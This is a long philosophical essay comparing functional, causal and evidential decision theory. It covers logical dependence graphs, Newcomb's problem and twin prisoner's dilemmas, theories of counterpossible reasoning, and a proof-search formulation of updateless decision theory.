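In a thought experiment, Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine out of cords and pegs, and cartographers in Song dynasty China automate the abacus. Neither group knows of the other, but both use their machines to multiply 758439 by 990452. An observer knows that both machines work but hasn't done the multiplication, so for each output she assigns probability one half to the third digit being odd. She then sees that the Chinese machine's third digit is odd. If her graph has one variable for each output and no arrow between them, her probability that the Mayan machine's third digit is even stays at one half, when it should drop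 to practically zero.

She might try adding a variable for the physical state of each machine, and behind these a common cause to cover any history that the machines share. But once she knows the two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, the common cause has nothing to add, and her graph makes the outputs *o*₁ and *o*₂ independent:

P(*o*₁, *o*₂ | *s*₁, *s*₂) = P(*o*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*o*₂ | *s*₂).

For someone who can't work out the product, each factor in the probability calculation is still one half, so she assigns probability one half to the machines disagreeing. Altair solves this problem by adding a logical node, a variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each output. When the observer sees the Chinese digit, she learns about the product, and therefore about the Mayan digit.

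The example shows that causal variables alone can't represent what this observer ought to believe. It supports FDT less than it seems to, because her difficulty is that she doesn't know what follows from the machines' states. Anyone who works out that the product is 751,197,424,428 can predict both outputs without a logical node. Altair accordingly defines such a node as representing the uncertainty of whoever builds the graph. The observer also only updates on what she learns and never intervenes on the product. A follower of EDT can update equally well, and an arrow straight from one output to the other would have given her the same probabilities. FDT needs the arrows to represent what would have been different if the function had returned something else, and the example doesn't show that they do.

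They also do not show where the nodes should go. Altair outlines a procedure for large graphs: find every variable that is the result of a calculation, group those that result from the same calculation, and give each group a logical node. The indeterminacy objection applies to the second step, and Altair says that placing the nodes is "not yet an algorithmic process". In his graph for the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's choice has arrows from two nodes, one for timeless decision theory and one for whatever else the opponent might be running. Whether cooperating is better then depends on the probabilities attached to those arrows, which must also come from outside the graph.

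### What an experiment can test

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how one could in principle obtain the probabilities that CDT needs. An experimenter finds sufficiently similar agents who face the same problem, assigns them acts at random, and records their payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, she could wait until the predictor had filled the boxes for 1,000 players, then toss a coin for each player to decide whether they take one box or both. If the act has no effect on box B, the box will be full about equally often in the two groups. She has to intervene from outside, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the coin tosses.

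Observational data can count against a causal graph. If predisposition is the only link between act and prediction in the graph, then the two should be statistically independent among players with the same predisposition. If they aren't, the graph is missing an arrow or a variable.

Neither method works for the logical node. An experimenter can't randomly assign outputs to a decision function. If she rewrites a player's program, the player will compute a different function, and the original function's outputs will stay the same. Correlations don't help either, because a function's output for a given input never varies and so can't be correlated with anything. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that causal arrows have the advantage here, thanks to Pearl, and they are unsure whether anyone can construct a satisfactory graph of logical dependence within his framework.

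Experiments can establish much of what an agent using FDT needs to know, so critics can easily overstate this contrast. An experimenter could rewrite players' programs *before* the prediction and see whether the predictor responds, or give two calculators thousands of random sums and check whether they keep agreeing. She can't test the further claim that a process depends on the agent's own logical node, so that the agent should suppose a different output there whenever she supposes a different one of her own. Rewriting the programs comes close to testing this if the predictor has studied the agent. But if the other process is an independently built twin, rewriting the agent's program doesn't change the twin, and the experiment gives no reason to draw an arrow from the agent's logical node to the twin.

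### Indeterminacy in CDT

CDT's graphs also depend on choices that the facts do not obviously settle, including which variables to use. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that CDT needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single, atomic node. It says this representation may be useful in practice but expresses doubt that it allows CDT to identify the best action.

For example, imagine a machine that fills box B the moment the agent's arm starts to move towards B alone. If the act variable stands for the whole movement, an arrow runs from it to B, and CDT recommends taking one box. If it stands for the closing of her hand a second later, no arrow runs from it to B, and CDT recommends taking both. A graph with a variable for each stage of the movement represents all the causal facts, but the agent must still decide which variable she is now setting. The philosopher Wolfgang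 Spohn, whose work Altair discusses, adds variables for intentions to graphs of Newcomb's problem, and in 2012 he argued that causal decision theorists should take one box, so followers of CDT can disagree about its most famous verdict.

They also disagree about how to suppose that one has acted differently. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses a watch to illustrate the kind of supposition they have in mind. Learning that she owns a Rolex gives someone evidence that she is rich, but acquiring one makes her poorer. Philosophers have made this kind of supposition precise in several ways. Some consider the possible worlds where she performs the act that are most similar to the actual world, though similarity between worlds is itself vague. Others use chances conditional on the act, and Pearl uses interventions in a causal model. Fusco considers it an open question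 whether these accounts are equivalent, even though David Lewis argued in 1981 that the leading ones are.

In Newcomb's problem, this matters very little. CDT's verdict depends only on the principle that supposing an act does not change the probability of anything the agent is certain the act does not causally influence. The prediction was made yesterday, so its probability stays the same whichever account the agent prefers.

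### Two bets on the laws of nature

Determinism causes more serious trouble, because the past and the laws then jointly fix what the agent will do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that if an agent's decision procedure is deterministic, every theory requires the agent to consider acts that it could not in fact have chosen. Adam Elga, developing an idea of Arif Ahmed's, turned the difficulty into a proof against CDT in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022).

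In the version Fusco presents, an agent is very confident of a deterministic theory, *D*, and faces two bets. In each, she either raises her hand or keeps it down.

- In the first bet, she wins a prize for raising her hand if *D* is true, or the same prize for keeping it down if *D* is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it.
- In the second, she gets a million if *H* is true, and a thousand for keeping her hand down whether or not *H* is true. *H* is a proposition about the distant past, describing the initial conditions that, according to *D*, lead to her raising her hand. She can't affect the past, so CDT tells her to keep it down.

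Elga assumes that her suppositions never give any probability to combinations that *D* excludes. If she supposes that her hand is up, *D* can then be true only if *H* is, so *H* is at least as probable as *D*. If she supposes that it is down, *H* can be true only if *D* is false, so *H* is at most as probable as *D*'s being false. Writing P(up) and P(down) for her probabilities under the two suppositions, we get

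P(up)(*H*) ≥ P(up)(*D*) > P(down)(not *D*) ≥ P(down)(*H*).

The middle inequality makes raising her hand the better choice in the first bet. It follows that *H* is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand, although she cannot influence it. If *D* has a probability of 0.95 under both suppositions, raising her hand in the second bet is worth at least 950,000 and keeping it down is worth at most 51,000. Elga proves that, whatever the probabilities, she cannot make the obvious choice in the first bet and also make CDT's choice in the second for every size of the two prizes.

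A follower of CDT could reject Elga's assumption. This fits the do-operator, which cuts every arrow into the act and leaves the past and the laws unchanged. But *D* and *H* together entail that her hand goes up, so she would be giving positive probability to a contradiction. Critics usually treat suppositions like this as peculiar to FDT.

Fusco keeps the assumption but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities for both bets. She points out that under CDT, an act's value can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform it. In one of her examples, an accurate predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken after predicting that the agent will stay there, or $15 in Secaucus after predicting that the agent will go there. An agent who starts out 75% confident that she will stay values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. Leaning towards staying makes her more confident that the money is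 in Hoboken, so she stays.

In a second example, the predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem. Going is better by $5 however confident the agent is that the $20 is in her account, so she goes, and on the way she becomes confident that it isn't there. She started with the same probabilities in both examples but acted on different ones. Fusco argues that the same can happen with Elga's bets, so Elga's proof doesn't rule out an agent who begins with one set of probabilities and makes both of CDT's choices.

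If the agent faces both predictors at once, the prizes add up. Staying is then worth $22.50 and going $23.75, so she goes. This does not conflict with either earlier answer, because the combined problem is no longer a Newcomb problem. If she was predicted to stay, staying pays $30 and going pays $25.

The reply is good, but it adds to what CDT leaves open. An agent who was only 25% confident of staying would have gone to Secaucus in the first example as well. The verdict also depends on the rule she uses to revise her confidence. Under the standard rules, due to Brian Skyrms, her confidence that she will stay rises from 75% to certainty, and she gets $10. Fusco favours a version that would let her go for the $15 even though her prospects at first look worse. None of this affects Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 whatever the agent expects to do.

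A defender of FDT has considered a bet almost identical to Elga's second. The agent gets a million if the state of the universe a minute ago logically implied that she would now raise her hand. She gets a thousand if she keeps it still. The defender holds that she should raise it, because she determines this fact about the past without changing anything physical. But the state of the universe a minute ago also includes the condition of everyone's arteries. An FDT graph must therefore let the past vary in one respect while holding it fixed in others. Otherwise, the agent in the smoking lesion problem would be choosing whether to have the lesion.

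Both theories leave something to the agent, but Demski's comparison with a Bayesian's probabilities works better for causal arrows than for logical dependence. He suggests that claims about what would follow from a different output could be subjective, as those probabilities are, so nobody has to discover a fact about them before applying the theory. Two people who start with different opinions about whether pressing a switch lights a lamp will come to agree if they press it often enough. If they disagree about which processes depend on a logical node, no amount of evidence has to bring them to agreement.

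### Dependence on the choice of source code

If causal arrows are easier to test, FDT would benefit from defining its logical arrows in terms of them. One defender proposed such a definition in 2020, under which a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that the prediction relies on correlations that nobody could break by choosing which source code the agent runs.

The definition gives sensible results for many predictors. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take two, and a predictor bases its predictions on eye colour. If a brown-eyed agent were given a program that always takes both boxes, the predictor would still expect her to take one. This breaks the correlation, so the prediction does not depend on her. If the predictor instead relies on how the agent behaved in earlier games, a different program would have produced a different record, so the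 prediction does depend on her. One could test both claims by installing programs at random before the games begin. On this proposal, FDT amounts to using CDT to choose the source code one has when entering a problem.

A published critique argued that the new definition was unnecessary. The new definition's author had believed in 2020 that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excluded predictions based on past behaviour. The critic replied that the agent's past choices were outputs of her decision function and that the prediction depends causally on those choices. He knew of no significant decision problem that only the new definition covered. He also disliked its restriction to predictors, since dependence need not involve prediction.

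The critic's own example makes the old definition seem less clear than he supposed. A predictor looks at 100 earlier games and fills box B if the agent took one box in more than half of them. An agent who knows this can take one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of nearly $1,000,500. But then her function returns different outputs in different games, so each game needs its own variable, and it is no longer obvious which past choices she should imagine being different when she considers the present one. The proposal's author made a similar point when he replied that his definition gave clearer guidance if an agent could change her strategy. The critic thought that neither definition gave full dependence in such a case.

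Another defender of FDT's general approach denied that agents choose their source code. On this view, an agent's algorithm is fixed and she chooses only its output. A mind reader might reward only agents whose code picks the first option in alphabetical order, and punish any agent that reaches the same choice by other means. Someone preparing to meet this mind reader should install the alphabetical code, but that does not make alphabetical choice rational. FDT's claims concern cases where the payoff depends on what an agent chooses, not on how she chooses it.

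Another problem is that the definition makes dependence testable by excluding the cases that motivated the logical node, which are where FDT most needs a logical arrow. Suppose two groups on opposite sides of the universe independently build matching agents. Choosing new source code for one agent doesn't change the other, so the correlation breaks. By this definition, neither agent depends on the other, and each should defect in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin. Altair's calculators would be independent for the same reason.

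### Decision rules as variables

MacDermott and colleagues make more progress with mechanised causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is her decision rule, and the mechanism of the prediction is the way the predictor arrives at it. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because a predictor who has studied the rule bases the prediction on it.

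They can then state the three theories as different operations on one graph. If *D* is now the agent's decision, *D̃* her decision rule and *U* her utility, the theories maximise the following quantities, leaving out what she observes beforehand:

| Theory | Quantity | Effect in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(*U* given *D* = *d*) | the act is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction |
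| CDT | E(*U* given do(*D* = *d*)) | cuts the arrow from rule to act; the prediction stays fixed |
| FDT | E(*U* given do(*D̃* = *d̃*)) | changes both the act and the prediction |

FDT also differs from EDT and CDT in that it does not condition on what the agent has observed, a feature known as updatelessness. This is why FDT takes one box even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither the standard nor the transparent version of Newcomb's problem involves a logical arrow. A theory that used only physical causes would take one box in both versions if it intervened on the decision rule and ignored observations.

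The smoking lesion fits this scheme as well. One arrow runs from the lesion to the agent's decision rule, since the lesion affects her tastes, and another runs from the lesion to cancer. Intervening on the rule cuts only the first arrow, so the chance of cancer stays the same and she should smoke. FDT's two best-known verdicts then follow from graphs with only causal arrows, and an experimenter could check each arrow. A follower of CDT can still object that the agent's rule was already in place when the predictor examined it, and that she should now be choosing an act. But that disagreement is about whether she should choose a rule or an act, and it doesn't depend on any indeterminacy in the graph.

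The indeterminacy also arises in MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twins case, where both players have the same source code and a computer compiles it into a decision rule for each. They observe that a causal model must specify how one would measure each variable and how one would intervene on it. Intervening on the agent's rule could mean altering the compiled program on her own machine, which leaves the twin's rule unchanged, so she should defect. It could also mean changing how the source code compiles everywhere. An arrow then runs from her rule to the twin's, and she should cooperate. Pearl's theory uses the first, physical reading. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the second reading, which treats the rule as an abstract logical variable, to FDT, but they don't derive it from anything more basic.

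Even the direction of the new arrow depends on whose point of view the graph represents. MacDermott and colleagues use one agent's, so the arrow runs from her rule to her twin's, while the twin would reverse it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead have each rule influence the other.

A physical intervention can make these particular twins cooperate. Editing the source code before anyone compiles it changes both rules, and an experimenter could confirm this. Twins whose builders never met have no common file to edit. Their graph needs an arrow from one rule to the other, and only an intervention that changes what their shared function returns would reveal it.

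## Supposing that an algorithm had returned a different output

No experimenter can perform that intervention, but a follower of FDT has to perform it in her imagination, once for each option.

Suppose a simple agent's program contains two numbers, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, and returns the option with the larger number. Evaluating two-boxing under FDT requires supposing that this program, correctly executed, returned "two boxes". A loose wire could make the machine take both boxes, but then it would have failed to compute its function. The function itself could return "two boxes" only if 11,000 were larger than 990,000, or if something equally impossible were true. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks exactly which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm returns a different output, and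 what then happens to other algorithms, but leaves open whether these questions are meaningful.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a good account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although its falsehood may well be impossible. An agent also needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, about how other people's predictions of her would change, and people already reason about these with some success.

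The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so a mathematician who reasons from its falsehood may be describing how things are. The simple agent shares that uncertainty only until it has compared its two numbers. Before then, it could use ordinary conditional probabilities, but it would be treating its output as evidence, as EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such an evidential version of FDT and note that nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it would need when the condition is a false mathematical sentence.

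Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally like an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence is true. One could then ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph with logical nodes instead. The graph must therefore already contain the answers the operator would have supplied.

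### Imagining a different function instead

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′. Let *d* be the agent's actual decision function. Under FDT′, she works out how well she would do if she used each of a list of other functions in place of *d*, and then acts as the best one would. This seems to avoid impossible suppositions, because an agent could use a different function.

They reject the variant because it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The predictor predicted the output of *d*, so if the agent imagines using another function, *f*, while that prediction stays the same, the contents of box B also stay the same and two-boxing yields more. To favor one-boxing, as FDT does, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicted *d* had predicted it as if it behaved like *f*. But to work out how they would then respond, she would have to suppose that *d* behaves differently,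 which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz objects that mathematicians already have a way of supposing impossible things, and that it would make FDT unworkable. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add one. None of those primes divides the result, so there must be a larger prime, which contradicts the supposition. Mathematicians accept that all of this would be true if there were a largest prime, including the contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood in this way. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then if it recommended two, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

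The standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, has a similar result. It counts a counterfactual as true if the "then" part holds in the most similar possible worlds where the "if" part holds. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the counterfactual false, so all counterpossibles are trivially true. Philosophers call this view vacuism.

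*Against Vacuism* answers it by separating two projects. One is using a conditional to show that its "if" part is false, as in the proof about primes. The other is considering what an impossible situation would be like. In the second project, some counterpossibles are true and others false, and the paper gives examples from science. An agent using FDT is not trying to prove that her function doesn't return "two boxes", so she need not accept everything that follows from supposing that it does. But to accept only some of the consequences, she needs a rule for choosing them.

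An online essay, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, tries to turn Schwarz's objection to FDT's advantage. An agent can prove everything only when she supposes that FDT recommends an option it doesn't recommend. If she could detect and discard every option whose supposition lets her prove that 0 = 1, she would be left with the option FDT recommends. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* says that this probably won't work, and notes that FDT has no formal system yet and that failing to find a proof of consistency doesn't establish inconsistency.

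A deeper problem is that the test would approve whatever an agent's function returned. If the function returned "two boxes" in every Newcomb problem, the supposition that it returned "one box" would be the contradictory one, and the test would eliminate one-boxing. (Agents that choose by searching for proofs about their own code run into related trouble with false "if" parts.)

### A world without atoms

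MacAskill doubts that the agent could imagine anything useful even if she avoided contradictions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If one mathematical truth fails, he thinks, either mathematics must be radically different or every mathematical statement must be true. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines that either world would have no atoms or electrons, and therefore no value.

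If he is right, FDT again endorses whatever an agent already does. Suppose a world without atoms is worth 0. An agent whose function in fact returns "one box" then compares 990,000 for one-boxing with 0 for two-boxing, while an agent whose function in fact returns "two boxes" compares 11,000 for two-boxing with 0 for one-boxing.

Work on mathematical explanation suggests that the closest world need not be so barren. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) insist that anyone evaluating a counterfactual must specify what she is holding fixed. They discuss North American cicadas that emerge every 13 years. Because 13 is prime, a predator with a four-year cycle meets them only once in 52 years, whereas it would meet cicadas with a 12-year cycle every time they emerged. Baron and colleagues conclude that if 13 had not been prime, the cicadas would not have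 had 13-year cycles. This makes sense only if one leaves the insects, their predators and natural selection in place while changing the arithmetic. Baron and colleagues model such changes with structural equations, the same sort that underlie causal graphs. An agent who followed their approach could keep the atoms and change only her function's output and what depends on it.

The agent would still have to justify calling the result a change in *her function*. In *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, Tump (2021) objects that Baron and colleagues' approach changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. He also finds it hard to connect the altered number to its supposed consequence. The same objection applies to FDT, because if a function is a set of input-output pairs, a function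 with a different output is a different function. The agent therefore needs a reason to think that a predictor who responded to *d* would have responded in the same way to its replacement.

### Five ways for a sum to be false

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows how little the bare supposition settles. It gives five interpretations of the claim that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

| What is different | A consequence |
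|---|---|
| the sum itself, with every convention as it is now | subtracting equal numbers from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0 |
| addition, for this one pair of numbers | 1 + 6288 + 1047 can still be 7336, so it matters how one groups the numbers |
| the operation that "+" stands for, which might now be subtraction | 6288 + (−1048) is 7336 |
| the number that "1048" stands for | the place-value system no longer works, but the quantities add up as before |
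| the notation to the right of the equals sign, which is now in base 16 | one must write the answer as 1CA8 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, both displays are supposed to change if the sum were different. Whether they would depends on how we interpret that supposition. If it means that addition has an exception for this pair of numbers, both displays change. But if it means only that our numerals have different meanings, a calculator built by aliens who use their own numerals displays exactly what it displays now.

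The essay raises parallel questions about FDT. FDT recommends cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it had recommended defecting. If FDT has an exception for this problem alone, the twin defects and nothing else changes. If FDT uses a different procedure, such as CDT's, the twin defects and FDT's followers also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the only difference is that the name "FDT" refers to something else, both twins run the same program as before and cooperate. The first interpretation is closest to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat their examples, since they hold the function's other outputs fixed, though Schwarz asked whether they were entitled to. But the supposition itself doesn't require that interpretation.

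Schwarz also worries that the supposition isn't about a particular time. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but a claim about what a function returns applies at all times. A commenter on his post gave the example of three identical autopilots that control an aircraft by majority vote, issuing new commands many times a second. Under CDT, each autopilot treats the others' commands as fixed, so its own command almost never makes a difference. Under FDT, an autopilot that considers moving a flap supposes that all three give the same command. But it may also have to suppose that they gave this command in all similar past circumstances, which contradicts what the instruments show. The commenter concluded that FDT would crash the plane. Schwarz saw no reason why it should, since one can evaluate a supposition one knows to be false, though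 he thought it crazy to choose on that basis.

Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid the false history by giving each set of instrument readings its own variable, so that supposing a different output today would not change yesterday's commands. But autopilots whose sensors differed slightly would then have separate variables, like the twins whose rooms have different walls, and FDT would lose the link between them that made the theory useful.

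### The main accounts of counterpossibles

Kocurek groups theories of counterpossibles into three families. Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by how much they resemble the actual world. On such an account, "if FDT recommended two boxes, B would be empty" is true if B is empty in the most similar worlds in which FDT recommends two boxes. Grounding accounts extend causal models with variables for facts that could not have been otherwise, much as FDT's graphs do. On counterconventional accounts, someone who supposes an impossibility changes the meaning of her words.

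These theories explain how a counterpossible can be false, but an agent who wants to use one of the theories must first supply a ranking of worlds, a graph or a new interpretation. Kocurek suspects that no single ranking or graph works in every case and suggests developing different ones for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which ones earn them the most utility across typical scenarios. He grants that it would be more satisfying to know how an agent *should* assess the probability of a counterpossible.

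### Whether the probabilities are coherent

Such probabilities may not even be possible. Say that *d* in fact returns "one box", and the agent supposes that it returned "two boxes". Schwarz assumes that she remains certain of elementary arithmetic, because otherwise we could not tell what she would believe. But arithmetic, together with the definition of *d*, entails that *d* returns "one box". She is therefore certain of the premises but gives their conclusion a probability of zero. The standard axioms of probability forbid this, because they require whatever follows from a certainty to be certain too. MacAskill mentions the same worry.

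Kocurek replies that this objection confuses two languages. When a theorist describes what an agent believes, the word "not" may belong to the agent's language or to the theorist's. Think of each scenario the agent considers as a list of the sentences that are true in it, by her lights. A list can contain both *A* and "not *A*", just as a novel can contradict itself. The theorist can report this without contradicting herself, provided she doesn't say that the list both contains *A* and fails to contain it. Kocurek writes ¬*A* for the agent's negation and −*A* for the theorist's. When the agent supposes that *A* and ¬*A* are both true, her probabilities satisfy

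P(*A* and ¬*A*) = 1, but P(*A* and −*A*) = 0.

The axiom that P(−*A*) = 1 − P(*A*) still holds, because it concerns the theorist's negation.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent might consider two lists. Both contain ordinary arithmetic and the sentence "*d* returns two boxes". The first also contains "B is empty" and has a probability of 0.99, and the second contains "B is full" and has a probability of 0.01. Neither list contains everything that follows from it, but the probabilities add up to 1, and two-boxing is worth 11,000, as before.

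This answers the charge that the probabilities are incoherent, but it doesn't explain why the list with the empty box should be the more probable one. An agent who swapped the two probabilities would be just as coherent, but she would value two-boxing at 991,000 and prefer it to one-boxing by 1,000.

Distinguishing two kinds of negation also doesn't fully rescue a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make about FDT's foundations. They say that FDT satisfies a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubts this partly because of the incoherence, but also because supposing that FDT recommends an act can mean supposing that the agent does not perform it. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer avoids anyone he expects to refuse to pay. An agent who supposes that FDT recommends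 refusing should therefore suppose that nobody blackmails her, and so that she never refuses. Joyce's theorem doesn't allow for this, and the distinction between negations doesn't help.

### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek favours treating the agent's supposition as a shift in how she interprets her own terms, which requires no impossible worlds. "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" is true in the actual world if "+" means subtraction. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent pairs possible worlds with interpretations of her language. She looks for reasonable pairs that make the "if" part true and checks whether they also make the "then" part true. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak proved in 2021 that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, this approach yields the same logic as impossible worlds do. The two approaches diverge for richer languages. Reinterpreting terms also helps explain how people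 can know that a counterpossible is true, since they are good at considering what words might have meant.

A great many interpretations are possible, and Kocurek concedes that context has to determine which are reasonable. He says that the problem of counterpossibles remains, in a sense.

The remaining problem for FDT is largely the problem of sameness. Suppose that an agent wants to know whether her twin would defect if *d* returned "defect". She reinterprets "*d*" as the name of a function that does return "defect". If she thinks of her twin as someone who runs *d*, the reinterpretation applies to the twin too, so the twin defects. If she thinks of her twin as the person in the next room with a certain arrangement of neurons, the reinterpretation doesn't change what that description means, so the twin still cooperates. Both ways of thinking about the twin are consistent, and she has reason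 to prefer the first only if she already believes that running *d* is the relevant fact about her twin.

### An algorithm the agent might not have had

Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks that most agents don't need counterpossibles. As we saw, he allows "the agent's decision algorithm" to mean either the particular function she in fact uses (the *de re* reading) or whatever function she happens to use (the *de dicto* reading). The supposition that the algorithm returned "two boxes" is impossible on the *de re* reading, and false but possible on the *de dicto* reading, because she might have used a different function.

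Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2018. He asked why an agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option in the present problem, since such agents are possible. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT and keeps this fixed whatever she supposes, but he found no argument for that assumption.

Kocurek gives a condition, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, under which the two readings agree. Let *δ* be the function that the agent actually uses. She satisfies the condition if she remains certain that she uses *δ* under each of two suppositions:

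- *A*: whatever function she uses returns "two boxes".
- *B*: *δ* returns "two boxes".

If she remains certain that she uses *δ*, then she must be certain of *B* when she supposes *A*, and certain of *A* when she supposes *B*. On the modest assumption that suppositions which guarantee each other lead to the same probabilities for everything else, each option has the same expected utility under *A* as under *B*.

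Humans rarely satisfy this condition, because they don't know which function describes their decision-making. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may suit artificial agents better, since they may have access to their own source code, and FDT's proponents originally had such agents in mind.

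Access to its own code is not enough for a program to satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, which requires it to remain certain of its algorithm *while supposing* that its output was different. A program that has read every line of its code can still ask what would have happened if its programmer had installed different code, just as someone who knows she took the train can ask what would have happened if she had driven. Kocurek notes that the requirement violates a principle some philosophers accept, that any possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. By that principle, a program that supposes a different output should first consider a possible world where it runs different code.

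The *de dicto* reading also gives FDT′ a better defence than Yudkowsky and Soares allowed. They objected that the predictor predicted *d*, so imagining a different function would leave the prediction unchanged. This is correct if the agent imagines replacing *d* after the prediction. But she can instead imagine that she had been using *f* all along, without supposing that *d* behaved like *f*. A predictor who scanned her yesterday would then have scanned an agent who used *f*.

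The reading also makes FDT more similar to CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT also requires impossible suppositions, because its followers imagine a different act while holding the decision function's output fixed. Schwarz denies this, saying that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returned "one box". Followers of both theories can then start from the same possible situation, in which the agent's algorithm returns "one box" and she acts on it. They disagree about whether yesterday's prediction would have been different in that situation.

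### Whether the sameness problem remains

If the predictor examined the agent, the *de dicto* reading makes it unnecessary to ask whether they run the same algorithm. The agent only has to ask whether the predictor would have predicted something else if the agent had used a different algorithm, and the answer depends on where the predictor got her information. A predictor who goes only by eye colour would have made the same prediction whatever algorithm the agent used, so the agent should take both boxes. Another predictor might rely on an appointment book, as Death does in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A different algorithm would have led to a different entry if somebody wrote the entries after studying the agent, but not if somebody wrote them at random and happened to be right.

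This still leaves open *which* other algorithm the agent should imagine. Suppose that the predictor gave each player a questionnaire about decision theory and filled box B only for those whose answers agreed with FDT. An agent whose answers agreed now considers taking both boxes. If she had followed CDT, she would have answered differently, B would be empty, and she would get $1,000. If she had followed FDT with an exception for this one choice, her answers would have been the same and she would get $1,001,000. A predictor who simulated her in detail would have predicted two-boxing under either algorithm. So the *de dicto* reading gives a clear verdict against some predictors but not others, whereas CDT recommends two boxes against all of them.

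Kocurek claims that the *de dicto* reading also preserves FDT's verdicts in the smoking lesion and the problem about Death's appointment book. He does not list the twin prisoner's dilemma, and independently built twins remain a difficulty for the reading. An agent could try to restore the link between the twins by supposing that the algorithm *they both run* had been a different one. This is also possible, since both builders might have built something else. But she can suppose this only if there is a fact about whether the twins run the same algorithm, and she still needs a reason to imagine both algorithms changing rather than just her own.

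So an agent can avoid impossible suppositions and still face the sameness problem. It could also solve the sameness problem and still have to make impossible suppositions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats a theory of counterpossibles and a theory of similarity between algorithms as separate requirements for FDT. A commenter on the online essay *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that solving the problem of counterpossibles would leave the problem of similarity unsolved.

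The same participant quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto that shows how closely the two problems are connected in practice. Suppose a powerful predictor wants to know what an agent would do if a certain digit of π were odd, when in fact it is even. The predictor could simulate the agent and tell it that the digit is odd, but the agent might compute the digit itself and realise it is in a simulation. To prevent this, the predictor would have to falsify the part of the agent's reasoning that computes the digit, and Soto sees no principled way to single out that part.

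Another participant replied that some part of the agent's reasoning obviously computes the digit. This is plausible when the agent calculates it in one place by a familiar method. But an agent might check the digit in several ways, or infer it from another result, and the predictor would have to decide how many of these steps to falsify. An agent who supposes that *d* returned something else must make the same decision about her own reasoning and that of every predictor and twin whose reasoning might include *d*.

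## Deriving dependence from proofs about source code

An agent that is itself a program could work from a formal description of the world that contains its own source code. It would count an outcome as depending on its act if it could prove a sentence of the form "if I do *a*, the result is *u*". It therefore wouldn't need to be told which predictors or twins run its algorithm.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein turn to proofs because an agent that uses a graph of logical dependence must recognise its own algorithm in an opponent. They ask how it could do so if the opponent's program is written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. They argue that a search for proofs "obviates the need to identify the agent in the environment".

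### The algorithm

The resulting theory is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that also chooses among outputs of the agent's algorithm. People call it modal UDT when they state it in the modal logic of provability. The agent is a program A, and a second program, the world program, contains A and computes the agent's payoff. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs, and about its own proofs, because both can be coded as numbers. The agent proceeds as follows:

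1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and the possible acts in some fixed order.
2. Start with the best outcome. For each act in turn, check whether PA proves "if A returns this act, the world program returns this outcome". If it does, perform that act and stop.
3. If no act passes, go on to the next-best outcome and check every act again.
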